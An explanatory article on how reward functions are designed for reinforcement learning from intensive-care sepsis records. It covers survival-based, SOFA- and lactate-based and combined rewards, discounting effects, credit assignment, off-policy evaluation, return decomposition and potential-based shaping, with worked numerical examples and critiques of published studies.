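# Reward design for clinical reinforcement learning: survival, organ-failure scores and other physiological targets

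## The reward in learning treatment from intensive-care records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training steers the program towards decisions that make the total reward as large as possible. Researchers have applied the method to intensive care unit (ICU) records, hoping to find better rules for treating very sick patients than the ones doctors now follow. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 such studies between 2010 and October 2019, 17 of them from the last three years of that period. Most were about drug doses.

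The reward in a board game is easy to define, because a win can add points and a loss can subtract them. Hospital records contain blood pressures, laboratory results, drug doses and a date of discharge or death, but no reward. Someone has to decide which of these count as success, and by how much, before any learning can start. Much of the work on that decision concerns sepsis.

### Sepsis and its measurements

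Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline, gives figures of about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. It uses the definitions from Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*. Under these, a patient with an infection has sepsis once their score on SOFA, a measure of organ failure, has risen by two points or more. More than 10% of such patients die in hospital. In septic shock, the most severe form, the patient needs drugs to maintain blood pressure even after receiving enough fluid, and blood lactate is above 2 mmol/L. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

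While antibiotics treat the infection, doctors keep blood reaching the organs mainly with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure, mostly by narrowing the blood vessels. In the Society of Critical Care Medicine's (SCCM) *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the guideline panel suggests giving patients with shock or poor blood flow from sepsis at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. If blood pressure stays low, it advises vasopressors, starting with norepinephrine. For patients whose blood flow is still poor after this, the panel suggests either a generous or a sparing approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital, and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Doctors therefore vary considerably in what they give, and a learning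 program has to learn from this variation.

Mean arterial pressure (MAP) and lactate are two of the three measurements that recur in the rewards. MAP is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. For septic shock, the 2026 panel recommends an initial target of 65 mmHg and suggests 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older. Lactate tends to rise in the blood when tissues lack oxygen or the body is under severe stress. The panel suggests measuring it repeatedly to guide treatment but advises against simply giving fluid until the value is normal.

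SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (worst), for a total of 0 to 24. Four of the ratings come from fairly direct measurements: platelets for clotting, bilirubin for the liver, a coma scale for the brain, and creatinine or urine output for the kidneys. The lungs are rated on blood oxygen relative to the oxygen the patient breathes in, with the two worst grades reserved for patients on breathing support. For circulation, a mean arterial pressure (MAP) below 70 mmHg scores 1, but higher scores depend on which drugs the patient is getting and at what dose. Norepinephrine scores 3 at up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 4 above that. A doctor who turns the infusion down from 0.12 to 0.08 therefore lowers the score by a point, even if the patient's condition hasn't improved.

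Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, point out that the inventors of SOFA meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death. It does predict death to a degree. Singer and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.74 for ICU patients with suspected infection in one large American hospital system. This means, roughly, that a patient who died had a higher score than a patient who lived in about 74 of 100 random pairs, compared with 50 by chance. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025), published in late October 2025, introduced a revised score with the same six organ systems but new thresholds and a longer list of drugs and devices, so earlier studies use the original.

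### From a hospital stay to a trajectory

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) show the usual way to turn a patient's chart into data a learning program can use. They took 17,898 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of ICU stays, and kept the records from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They divided this period into four-hour windows, at most 18 per patient. Where a window held several readings of the same measurement, they took the mean or the sum.

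Each window yields a *state*, a list of 48 numbers that describe the patient, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and SOFA score. It also yields an *action*, the treatment the doctors gave. Raghu and colleagues recorded the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in the window and sorted each into five levels, one for none and four for increasing amounts, which makes 25 possible actions. The researchers add a *reward* for each step, and the sequence of states, actions and rewards in time order is the patient's *trajectory*.

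This set-up is still in use. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses 25,370 stays from a newer database, but keeps the 72-hour maximum, the four-hour steps and the 25 actions. Four-hour steps are long for septic shock, when a nurse may adjust a norepinephrine infusion several times within one step. Some groups use shorter steps, such as the one-hour steps in *medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026). *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours in otherwise identical set-ups, and found support for alternatives to four-hour steps.

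What comes out of training is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state (or a probability to each action). Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol, only with far more detail about the individual patient. The best policy is the one with the highest expected *return*, the sum of the rewards over the rest of the stay:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and r₂ is the one after it. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

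Many of these programs find a policy by way of *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return to expect from taking that action now and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the Q-values have to fit together from one step to the next:

Q(state, action) = expected value of [ reward + γ · (highest Q-value in the next state) ]

Q-learning, the method behind Raghu and colleagues' system, uses this equation as a correction rule. The program starts with arbitrary Q-values and goes through the recorded steps repeatedly. At each step, it moves its current Q-value a little towards the recorded reward plus the discounted best Q-value of the next state. Information about how a stay ended therefore spreads back, one step at a time, from the end of the stay to the beginning. Once the values have settled, the policy is to take the action with the highest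 Q-value in each state. Every correction uses the reward, so a different reward gives different Q-values and possibly different treatment.

A program learning a video game can try a bad move and see what happens, but researchers can't let one try random doses on patients in shock. Learning in this field is therefore *offline*, meaning that the program learns only from existing records. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that when a combination of state and action is rare or absent in the records, its Q-value is an extrapolation. The value is often too high, and the program can't correct it by trying the action and observing the result.

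They cite an example from Gottesman and colleagues. An early policy trained with a penalty for high SOFA scores recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and those patients also had high scores, so the program learned to associate aggressive treatment with low rewards. It had no trajectories of very sick patients left untreated, so it could not learn that they would have done worse. The researchers who trained the policy had attributed its advice to the small number of severe cases.

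The same restriction applies to testing. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating from the old records how well a new policy would have done. Importance sampling, a common approach, gives each patient a weight equal to the probability that the new policy would have chosen the treatments the patient actually got, divided by the probability that the doctors would choose them. The estimate is the average of the weighted returns. It is correct on average but very unstable, since a handful of patients may carry nearly all the weight. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. (Xu and colleagues incorrectly call WIS unbiased.) Both methods give results in the units of the reward used to compute the returns. A high WIS score on a SOFA reward means that SOFA is estimated to improve, but it is not a direct estimate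 of the effect on deaths.

### Three families of reward

A *survival reward* is zero at every step until the last, then positive if the patient lived and negative if the patient died. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example, the "AI Clinician". In this model, the return of a treatment lies between −100 and +100, and maximising it maximises expected survival at 90 days. Other studies in Liu and colleagues' review used +15 and −15 and counted deaths up to hospital discharge. The size of the reward matters only when other rewards are added, because multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change the best policy. The cutoff date for counting deaths, which also differs between studies, matters even when survival is the only reward.

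A survival reward is appealing because hardly anyone disputes the goal, but it gives the program little information. Each of Raghu and colleagues' patients supplies one outcome for as many as 18 decisions, and most of those outcomes are the same, since 15,583 of the 17,898 patients (87%) survived. The program has to work out which decisions made the difference, a problem known as *credit assignment*. Tan and colleagues add that the reward is the same for all survivors, whether they recovered quickly or left the unit with lasting complications.

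An *intermediate reward* arrives at each step and depends on the value of some measurement or how it has changed. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MedGym, a set of simulated treatment tasks that includes a sepsis task with a reward based on SOFA. MedGym's designers consider the score more suitable for judging treatment step by step than a purely terminal outcome. They also smooth out its thresholds, so that a change too small to shift the official score still changes the reward. Feedback at every step makes credit assignment much easier, but the program now learns to improve the score rather than survival. Whether patients benefit depends on how closely the two are related under the new policy, and records from the old policy are only a partial guide to that.

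A *combined reward* adds the two. Raghu and colleagues gave +15 for surviving the ICU stay and −15 for dying, plus a small reward or penalty at each step, calculated from SOFA and lactate. They reasoned that both measurements indicate a patient's overall health, and they chose the weights by experiment, keeping the step rewards small enough not to outweigh the final one. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses the same formula and weights nine years later and adds a penalty of 10 for breaking sepsis guidelines. Xu and colleagues object that the choice of measurements and weights in such rewards is largely ad hoc, and that the final reward often outweighs the others so heavily that they have little effect.

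Later papers sometimes use other names for the three families. Borrowing from work on language models, Xu and colleagues call a survival reward an outcome reward model (ORM), an intermediate reward a process reward model (PRM), and the sum of the two an outcome-process reward model (OPRM).

### An invented patient

An invented patient makes the difference concrete. The patient has sepsis, has six readings four hours apart, and survives.

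| Hours since first reading | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The six readings span five treatment steps. A survival reward of 15 gives these steps 0, 0, 0, 0 and +15. A simple intermediate reward of one point for each one-point fall in SOFA gives −1, 0, +2, +1 and +1. A similar reward for lactate, with one point for each fall of 1 mmol/L, gives −1.0, +0.8, +1.2, +0.8 and +0.4. Adding the survival and SOFA rewards gives −1, 0, +2, +1 and +16.

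The two intermediate rewards already differ at the second step, which earns a reward for lactate but none for SOFA. The first step is more troubling because both measurements got worse, so both rewards penalize the treatment, although the patient might have got worse still on any other treatment. If the same patient, with the same six readings, had died a week later in the ICU, the intermediate rewards would be the same, but the survival reward would change from +15 to −15.

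The records don't determine which of these sequences the program should learn from. Someone who writes a bad reward for a game can discover the mistake by watching the program play, but Xu and colleagues note that this check is missing in a hospital. In the position paper *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025) start from the same contrast. They argue that writing the reward is the bottleneck in applying reinforcement learning to clinical data, and that researchers should benchmark and publish reward designs, and get credit for them, as research in their own right.

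## Theory: learning from survival at the end of a long stay

Survival needs the least design of the three kinds of reward, because a researcher only has to pick a date and check who was still alive on it. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) simulates sepsis care using data from about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. Survival earns 1 and everything else, including death, earns 0. Rewards aren't discounted, so a policy's expected return is the proportion of patients who survive under it, which is easier to interpret than the expected return from a SOFA reward.

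Survival is also hard to fake. Riachi and colleagues imagine a program that chooses which tests to order as well as which drugs to give. If bad results lower its reward, it may learn to stop ordering blood tests, so a worsening infection goes unrecorded. A death is recorded whatever tests the program orders. In *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks* (2021), Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues call patient outcomes the most appropriate rewards in healthcare, partly because a treatment that helps in the short term may do nothing in the long term.

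Survival is still a crude measure, because all survivors count the same. In an American study that Sanz Ausin and colleagues cite, 28.7% of sepsis survivors were back in hospital within 30 days. Riachi and colleagues point out that a reward with only two values cannot account for secondary aims such as a shorter stay or a lower cost. The larger problem is that a program can learn very little from such a reward.

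### How the final reward travels back

Written as a formula, the Q-learning correction is:

new Q = old Q + α · [ reward + γ · (highest Q in the next state) − old Q ]

The learning rate, α, sets how much of each correction the program makes. Take a patient who survives after 18 four-hour steps, with +100 at the end, α at 0.5, γ at 0.99 and every Q-value starting at 0. The program goes through the stay from beginning to end, then starts again. The last four steps develop like this:

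| Pass through the record | Step 15 | Step 16 | Step 17 | Step 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 24.8 | 75 |
| 3 | 0 | 12.3 | 49.5 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 30.6 | 68.1 | 93.8 |
| After many passes | 97.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |

On the first pass, only the last step's value changes, because every earlier step has a reward of 0 and leads to a state whose values are still 0. The first step's value stays at 0 until pass 18 and settles at about 84.

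A final reward of −100 may not affect the Q-values of earlier steps. The Q-value of the last treatment falls towards −100, but the rule corrects the step before it towards the *highest* Q-value in the last state. If some treatment that no doctor tried there still has its starting value of 0, then 0 is the highest, and the −100 has no effect on earlier steps. One remedy is to leave out treatments that doctors rarely gave in that state, as Sun and Tang do. If only the recorded treatment is left, −100 reaches earlier steps just as +100 does.

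Either way, all the steps of one stay get about the same credit. A useless dose at step 5 of the survivor's stay has a value of about 88, and a life-saving dose would have the same value. The program can distinguish them only by comparing patients who passed through the same state, got different treatments and had different outcomes. This is the credit assignment problem, and *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives it as the reason for adding an intermediate reward. Experts face the same problem. Choudhary and colleagues note that after a patient dies, it is generally impossible to say which step, done differently, would have saved them.

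Information about the outcome does reach the earlier steps. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, a network predicted a distribution of possible returns from each patient's current state alone. For patients who later died, the predictions already had two peaks 48 hours before death, and the peak for death grew as death approached. The network had therefore learned to recognise patients in danger, but a network can do this well without learning which treatment would change the outcome.

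### What a discount factor of 0.99 does

A discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward by only 1% per step, but the reduction compounds. The table shows how much of a final reward remains after discounting it back to an earlier decision.

| Time until the outcome | 1-hour steps | 2-hour steps | 4-hour steps | 8-hour steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 79% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| 3 days | 48% | 70% | 83% | 91% |
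| 5 days | 30% | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| 28 days | 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 43% |

At four-hour steps, a death on day 3 comes after 18 steps and counts as −83 at the start of the stay. A death on day 28 comes after 168 steps and counts as −18. A policy that delays deaths from day 3 to day 28 therefore gains 65 points per patient without saving any of them. Few people would call death after four weeks of intensive care less than a quarter as bad as death after three days, even if a later death is perhaps somewhat better than an early one. A researcher who uses a discount factor of 0.99 out of habit has made that judgement without arguing for it.

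Discounting has the opposite effect for survivors, since +100 is worth 83 on day 3 but only 18 on day 28. Suppose the reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, and a treatment raises survival from 80% to 82% but keeps every patient in the unit 12 hours longer. Those three extra steps reduce the treatment's return to 82 × 0.99³, or 79.6, compared with 80 without it, so the program would advise against the treatment despite the higher survival rate.

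Choudhary and colleagues mostly followed the design of the AI Clinician, but they set γ to 1 instead of 0.99 to put survival ahead of speed. In their simulation, the policy with the best survival also has longer stays than the doctors' policy, averaging 11.0 steps against 9.2. Discounting puts such a policy at a disadvantage.

How much this matters in practice depends on where the record stops. Many sepsis studies end the record after about 72 hours and put the final reward there, even if that reward is based on survival at day 28 or day 90. All deaths after the cutoff are then discounted equally, so postponing death can raise a policy's return only within the window.

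The discount factor is easy to misread, as Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2025) do in *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*. They trained a program on 2,198 patients with brain injuries to recommend ranges of temperature and blood pressure. It used two-hour steps over the first 72 hours, a final reward of +50 or −50 for survival or death by day 28, and 0.3 points for each point of change in SOFA. They write that a discount factor of 0.99 gives late deaths "nearly equal importance" to early ones. Over the 36 steps of their record, however, it reduces −50 to about −35, and over a record running to day 28 it would reduce the penalty to less than 2 points. Deaths on day 5 and day 27 do count equally in their data, but only because both penalties are applied at 72 hours.

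The study's main result also depends on these returns. Zhang and colleagues estimated an average return of 29.0 for the program and 27.1 for the doctors, then used the relation between return and survival in the records to convert these into survival rates of 88.0% and 81.1%. The confidence interval for the doctors' return, 24.6 to 29.6, includes the program's figure. About 83% of the patients survived to day 28, so the conversion is off by about two percentage points even for the care they actually received.

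*ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians judge AI studies, warns instead that high discount factors can amplify noise, because more of what happens later by chance enters each value. It suggests also trying factors of 0.5 to 0.7. That may be sensible with intermediate rewards, like those the guide discusses, but it can't work with a survival reward alone. At 0.7, a final reward of 100 is worth 0.16 at a distance of 18 steps.

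Discounting also makes the values hard to interpret. If the final rewards are +100 and −100, a Q-value of 60 could mean an 80% chance of survival with the outcome due immediately, or an 86% chance with the outcome due in three days. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) raises this problem and proposes a survival-based objective whose discount depends on the patient's state and treatment. The resulting values fitted clinical intuition better on a large sepsis cohort, which is encouraging but isn't evidence that the resulting treatment is better.

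### Luck and the number of patients

Setting γ to 1 removes the distortion and leaves the noise. Strong patients often survive poor care, and very ill ones die despite excellent care, so a single outcome says more about the patient than about the treatment. In Choudhary and colleagues' simulation, 78% of patients survive under the doctors' estimated policy, and 78% survive when a program picks doses at random. The best possible policy saves 88%. (The random doses aren't wild ones, because the simulation allows only treatments that doctors gave at least 20 times in the state concerned. Its designers also warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.)

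A simple trial shows what this noise costs. Suppose one treatment has a mortality of 20% and another 18%, and researchers assign patients to them at random. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the *power*), with a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction if there is none. The usual formula for the number of patients in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82] / (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000

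The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 6,000 patients per arm, the researchers can expect 1,200 deaths against 1,080. Chance typically moves that gap of 120 by about 43 in either direction, so they will usually detect it. With 500 per arm, they can expect 100 deaths against 90, and chance typically moves that gap of 10 by about 12.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects take many patients to detect. Detecting the ten-point gap between the doctors and the best policy in the simulation would take only about 220 patients per arm. But that gap is the joint effect of all the decisions in a stay. If one decision contributes two points, detecting its effect again takes thousands of patients.

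A learning program has to answer many such questions at once, with up to 25 treatments to compare in each state and no random assignment. Sun and Tang's cohort, which is large for the field, has 18,377 stays and 1,089 deaths. The comparison with a trial slightly understates how much Q-learning can learn from these data, because it also uses the outcomes of patients who didn't get the treatment. It estimates the value of the next state from everyone who passed through that state, so much of the later luck averages out. This method assumes that the state contains everything relevant about the patient. If the doctors saw something at the bedside that isn't in the record, the program will attribute its effects to the treatment.

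### Shorter steps, longer chains

Shorter steps show more of what happened between a treatment and its effect, but they also put more decisions between each treatment and the outcome. An 80-hour stay has 10 eight-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 100 is discounted to about 90 at the start of the stay with eight-hour steps, and to about 45 with one-hour steps.

Sun and Tang trained policies at time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. They gave a reward of +100 for survival and 0 for death, so postponing a death earned no reward. They used a discount factor of 0.99 per step for training and no discount for evaluation, so a policy's score is its estimated survival percentage. The doctors' score was 94.09. To test each policy on data with other step sizes, they translated its actions, for example by repeating an eight-hour action in each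 of the eight one-hour windows it covered.

They also compared two ways of estimating what the doctors would have done. The more stable one looked up the most similar recorded states and kept that estimate fixed during training. It gave these WIS scores:

| Step size of the test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
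| 1 hour | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 26–50 |
| 2 hours | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 45–81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 144–163 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 306–341 |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. The highest score, 97.6, has the smallest effective sample size, 26, so Sun and Tang treat it as unreliable. They conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies performed best and most steadily overall.

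The one-hour policies did not do clearly worse, as they should have if a longer chain of decisions badly damaged credit assignment. The evidence is thin, however. The test set had about 2,750 patients, but the one-hour policy's score on one-hour data rests on the equivalent of 48 patients, or about three deaths at the cohort's death rate. On four-hour data the four policies are practically tied, with confidence intervals from about 92 to 97. The discounting also changed with the step size, because a factor of 0.99 per hour is a much steeper discount than 0.99 per four hours. A fair match would have been about 0.9975 per hour.

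A discount can also depend on elapsed time. For records that keep their original, irregular timings, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) raises γ to the power of the time between decisions, so each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, however many decisions that day contains. An early discharge is still worth more than a late one. For records divided into fixed windows, the paper applies γ once per window, so the discount per day still depends on the window's length. Frost, Vaidya and Harris tested the effect of fixed windows in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where programs learned from recorded data and then treated 30 virtual patients. Every program that learned from four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the data, while programs that learned from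 the original timings with either of two Q-learning methods did better.

Part of the reason is that windows can reverse cause and effect. When a nurse sees high glucose and raises the insulin ten minutes later, both events usually fall into the same window, and the processed record shows the insulin first, as if it had caused the high glucose. In real ICU records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in over 70% of such pairs. They also found that retrospective evaluation on windowed data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved. Sun and Tang's scores come from the same kind of evaluation. Frost's programs received a glucose reward throughout, however, so the simulation shows the harm of coarse windows but not how well a program can learn from a single late outcome.

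### Spreading the outcome over the stay

Some researchers try to solve credit assignment before the reinforcement learning starts. In *return decomposition*, a separate program replaces the one late reward with a reward for each step, on the condition that the step rewards add up to the original. Sanz Ausin and colleagues do this with InferNet, a neural network that takes the state and action at one step and outputs a single number. They train it to make this error small over all recorded stays:

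error = (final reward − sum of the predicted step rewards)²

For a single patient, the condition barely constrains the rewards, because any split with the right total satisfies it. It becomes useful when the same network has to fit many patients. Suppose two patients have the same states and treatments at the first two steps and differ only at the third, and one ends with +100 and the other with −100. The network has to assign third-step rewards that differ by 200. It can divide the remainder between the two shared steps arbitrarily, until data from other patients who share only one of those steps narrow the options.

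If the sums match exactly and γ is 1, every stay keeps its original return, so the best policy stays the same (potential-based shaping also guarantees this, by a different method). Sanz Ausin and colleagues used a γ of 0.99 in their sepsis experiment, however, so moving a reward to an earlier step makes it count for more. The sums can't match exactly in medicine anyway, because two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. The network learns an average, and if the state leaves out how ill the patient was, a habit of the doctors can appear in that average as an effect of the treatment.

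InferGP, an earlier method from the same group, calculates the most likely rewards from the totals using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar situations have similar rewards. InferGP's computing time grows with the cube of the amount of data, so ten times as many records take about a thousand times as long, whereas InferNet's grows in proportion to the amount of data.

Sanz Ausin and colleagues first tested the idea where they knew the true step rewards. On a 14-by-7 grid with nine hidden rewards and penalties, Q-learning from the delayed total did no better than random moves, while Q-learning from InferNet's rewards did as well as with the true ones. When the program learned only from a fixed set of recorded games, it needed 10 games to find the best route with the true rewards and about 150 with either inference method. Learning from InferNet's rewards beat learning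 from the delayed total in 32 of 40 Atari video games. With random noise in the rewards, it did so in 30 games, and it matched or beat learning from the true step rewards in 23.

The clinical test used hospital records from 2,964 visits with septic shock and 2,964 without. The program chose among no treatment, oxygen, an anti-infection drug and a vasopressor. Its delayed reward depended on whether the patient went into shock or recovered, not on whether the patient died. Because the true step rewards were unknown, Sanz Ausin and colleagues grouped the visits by how often the doctors' treatment agreed with the policy's advice, then compared shock rates between the groups. With InferNet's rewards, the shock rate fell almost steadily as agreement rose and reached the lowest level of the three methods. InferGP showed the same trend less evenly, and the policy trained on the delayed reward showed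 no useful pattern.

They read this as evidence that the inferred rewards led to better shock prevention, assuming that treatment is adequate when doctors and the policy agree on it. But doctors give vasopressors when blood pressure is already failing, so the drug is a sign of shock. A policy that only advised vasopressors less often than the doctors did would agree with them less on patients in shock, and could produce the same falling curve without preventing any cases.

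## Theory: how intermediate rewards change the best treatment

InferNet derives a reward for each step from the final outcomes. More often, researchers who want feedback at every step write a reward formula by hand. Before any training, working through such a formula on paper shows how it can change the best policy.

### The SOFA-lactate formula

Raghu and colleagues calculate the reward for each step from the readings before and after it:

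reward = −0.025 × (1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0, otherwise 0)
  − 0.125 × (new SOFA − old SOFA)
  − 2 × tanh(new lactate − old lactate)

The final reward of +15 for survival or −15 for death is added to these intermediate rewards. Tanh stays close to its input for small changes and levels off at 1 for large ones. For example, tanh(0.4) is 0.38, tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(4) is 0.999. Raghu and colleagues used it because the largest lactate changes in their data were far bigger than the average one. It prevents lactate from adding or subtracting more than 2 points in a single step.

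The invented patient from the introduction, whose SOFA went 8, 9, 9, 7, 6, 5 and whose lactate went 4.0, 5.0, 4.2, 3.0, 2.2, 1.8, would earn these rewards before discounting:

| Part of the reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged SOFA | 0 | −0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.025 |
| Change in SOFA | −0.125 | 0 | +0.250 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
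| Change in lactate | −1.523 | +1.328 | +1.667 | +1.328 | +0.760 | +3.560 |
| Sum | −1.648 | +1.303 | +1.917 | +1.453 | +0.885 | +3.910 |

Survival would bring the total to 18.9. The intermediate reward depends mainly on lactate, which supplies about 3.6 of the 3.9 points. In this formula, a 1 mmol/L fall in lactate adds as much reward as a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is the difference between severe failure of several organs and none. The penalty for an unchanged SOFA score is 0.025 whether the score is 2 or 20, although Raghu and colleagues write that the reward should penalise high scores.

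### Copies and variants

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and Singh, 2018) keeps the formula and the constants, as does *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, the 2026 paper that trains a language model to recommend doses. The 2026 paper then multiplies each simulated patient's total by 0.1 and limits the result to between −2 and 2, or ±20 on the original scale. A survivor therefore can't gain more than 5 points from intermediate rewards. The limit also weakens the paper's 10-point penalty for breaking treatment guidelines. If a patient dies after a violation, the −15 for death and −10 for the violation add up to −25, but the limit raises the total to −20, which removes half of the penalty.

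*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studied the first 24 hours in two-hour steps and used different weights. It kept the weight of −2 for lactate, strengthened the weight for a change in SOFA from −0.125 to −1, and set the final reward at ±25. (The printed formula subtracts the new lactate from itself, presumably a misprint.) It also replaced the penalty for an unchanged SOFA score with −0.1 times the current score, so a high score is penalized more than a low one at every step.

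The level penalty can make an earlier death score better than a later one, because the penalties stop at death. A patient with a SOFA of 15 who dies after four hours receives a level penalty of 3 points over two steps, plus 25 for the death. If the same patient stays at 15 for the whole day and dies later in the ICU, the level penalty is 18 points, plus the same 25. Before discounting, the earlier death scores 15 points better.

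*Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses only a level penalty. The reward is minus the next SOFA score, with no term for survival. Dying therefore ends the penalties here too, unless the simulated record continues after death with a high score. The paper sets γ at 0.7 to emphasise short-term effects, so a SOFA score six steps after the next one counts only 12% as much.

The SOFA-lactate reward has also become a standard baseline. In Tan and colleagues' version, the first term applies tanh to the number of organ systems with a score above 0. Since tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(6) is 1.00, the term is almost the same for a patient with two failing organs as for one with six.

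Some groups keep SOFA but smooth it. *TECM* (2025), which studies heparin treatment for surgical patients with sepsis, explains why: a fall in platelet count from 149 to 102 leaves the score at 1, but a further fall to 99 raises it to 2. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) also smooths SOFA, but it removes lactate from the reward and instead sets a safety limit of 8.5 mmol/L on it.

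### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

All these formulas add something to survival or replace it. Whether an addition can change the best policy is a question with a mathematical answer. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to add rewards at every step without changing which policies are best. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*. It might be high for healthy patients and low for sick ones. The extra reward for moving from one state to the next is then:

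extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This is potential-based shaping. To see why it is harmless, take a stay with three treatments, which moves a patient from state s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. Discounted in the usual way, the extra rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T treatments, this *telescoping sum* equals γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state).

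No treatment can change the first state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The final state does depend on treatment, and the result holds only if its potential can't favour one policy over another. The standard solution is to treat the end of the stay as a special state with a potential of 0, whether the patient lived or died. (Another constant would also do if γ is 1. If γ is below 1, it would make the return depend on the length of the stay.)

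Suppose Φ is −0.125 times SOFA and γ is 1. The first four steps of the invented patient's stay earn −0.125, 0, +0.25 and +0.125. The last step, from a SOFA of 6 to the end state, earns 0 − (−0.125 × 6), or +0.75. The total is 1, which is 0.125 times the first score. If the patient's SOFA had climbed to 16 before death, the last step would have earned +2. This seemingly absurd bonus would follow net penalties of 1 for the rise from 8 to 16, so the total would again be 1. Every patient who starts at 8 has the same total.

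Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless one knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based term or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may produce a worse policy. They traced some well-known failures in reward design to additions that were not potential-based. Such a failure would arise if a robot earned a point for each metre it moved towards a door and lost nothing for each metre it moved back, because it could collect points forever by pacing back and forth.

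In a particular environment, some reward changes that fail the test of Ng and colleagues may still preserve the best policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of policy-preserving changes for a given task. A reward that fails the test can therefore change the best treatment, but whether it does so in intensive care depends on how patients respond.

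Potential-based shaping can speed up learning without changing the goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a program with shaping rewards makes the same corrections as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with each Q-value at the state's potential, Φ. If Φ is a good guess at a patient's prospects, the program has useful values for the first step without waiting 18 passes for the outcome to affect them.

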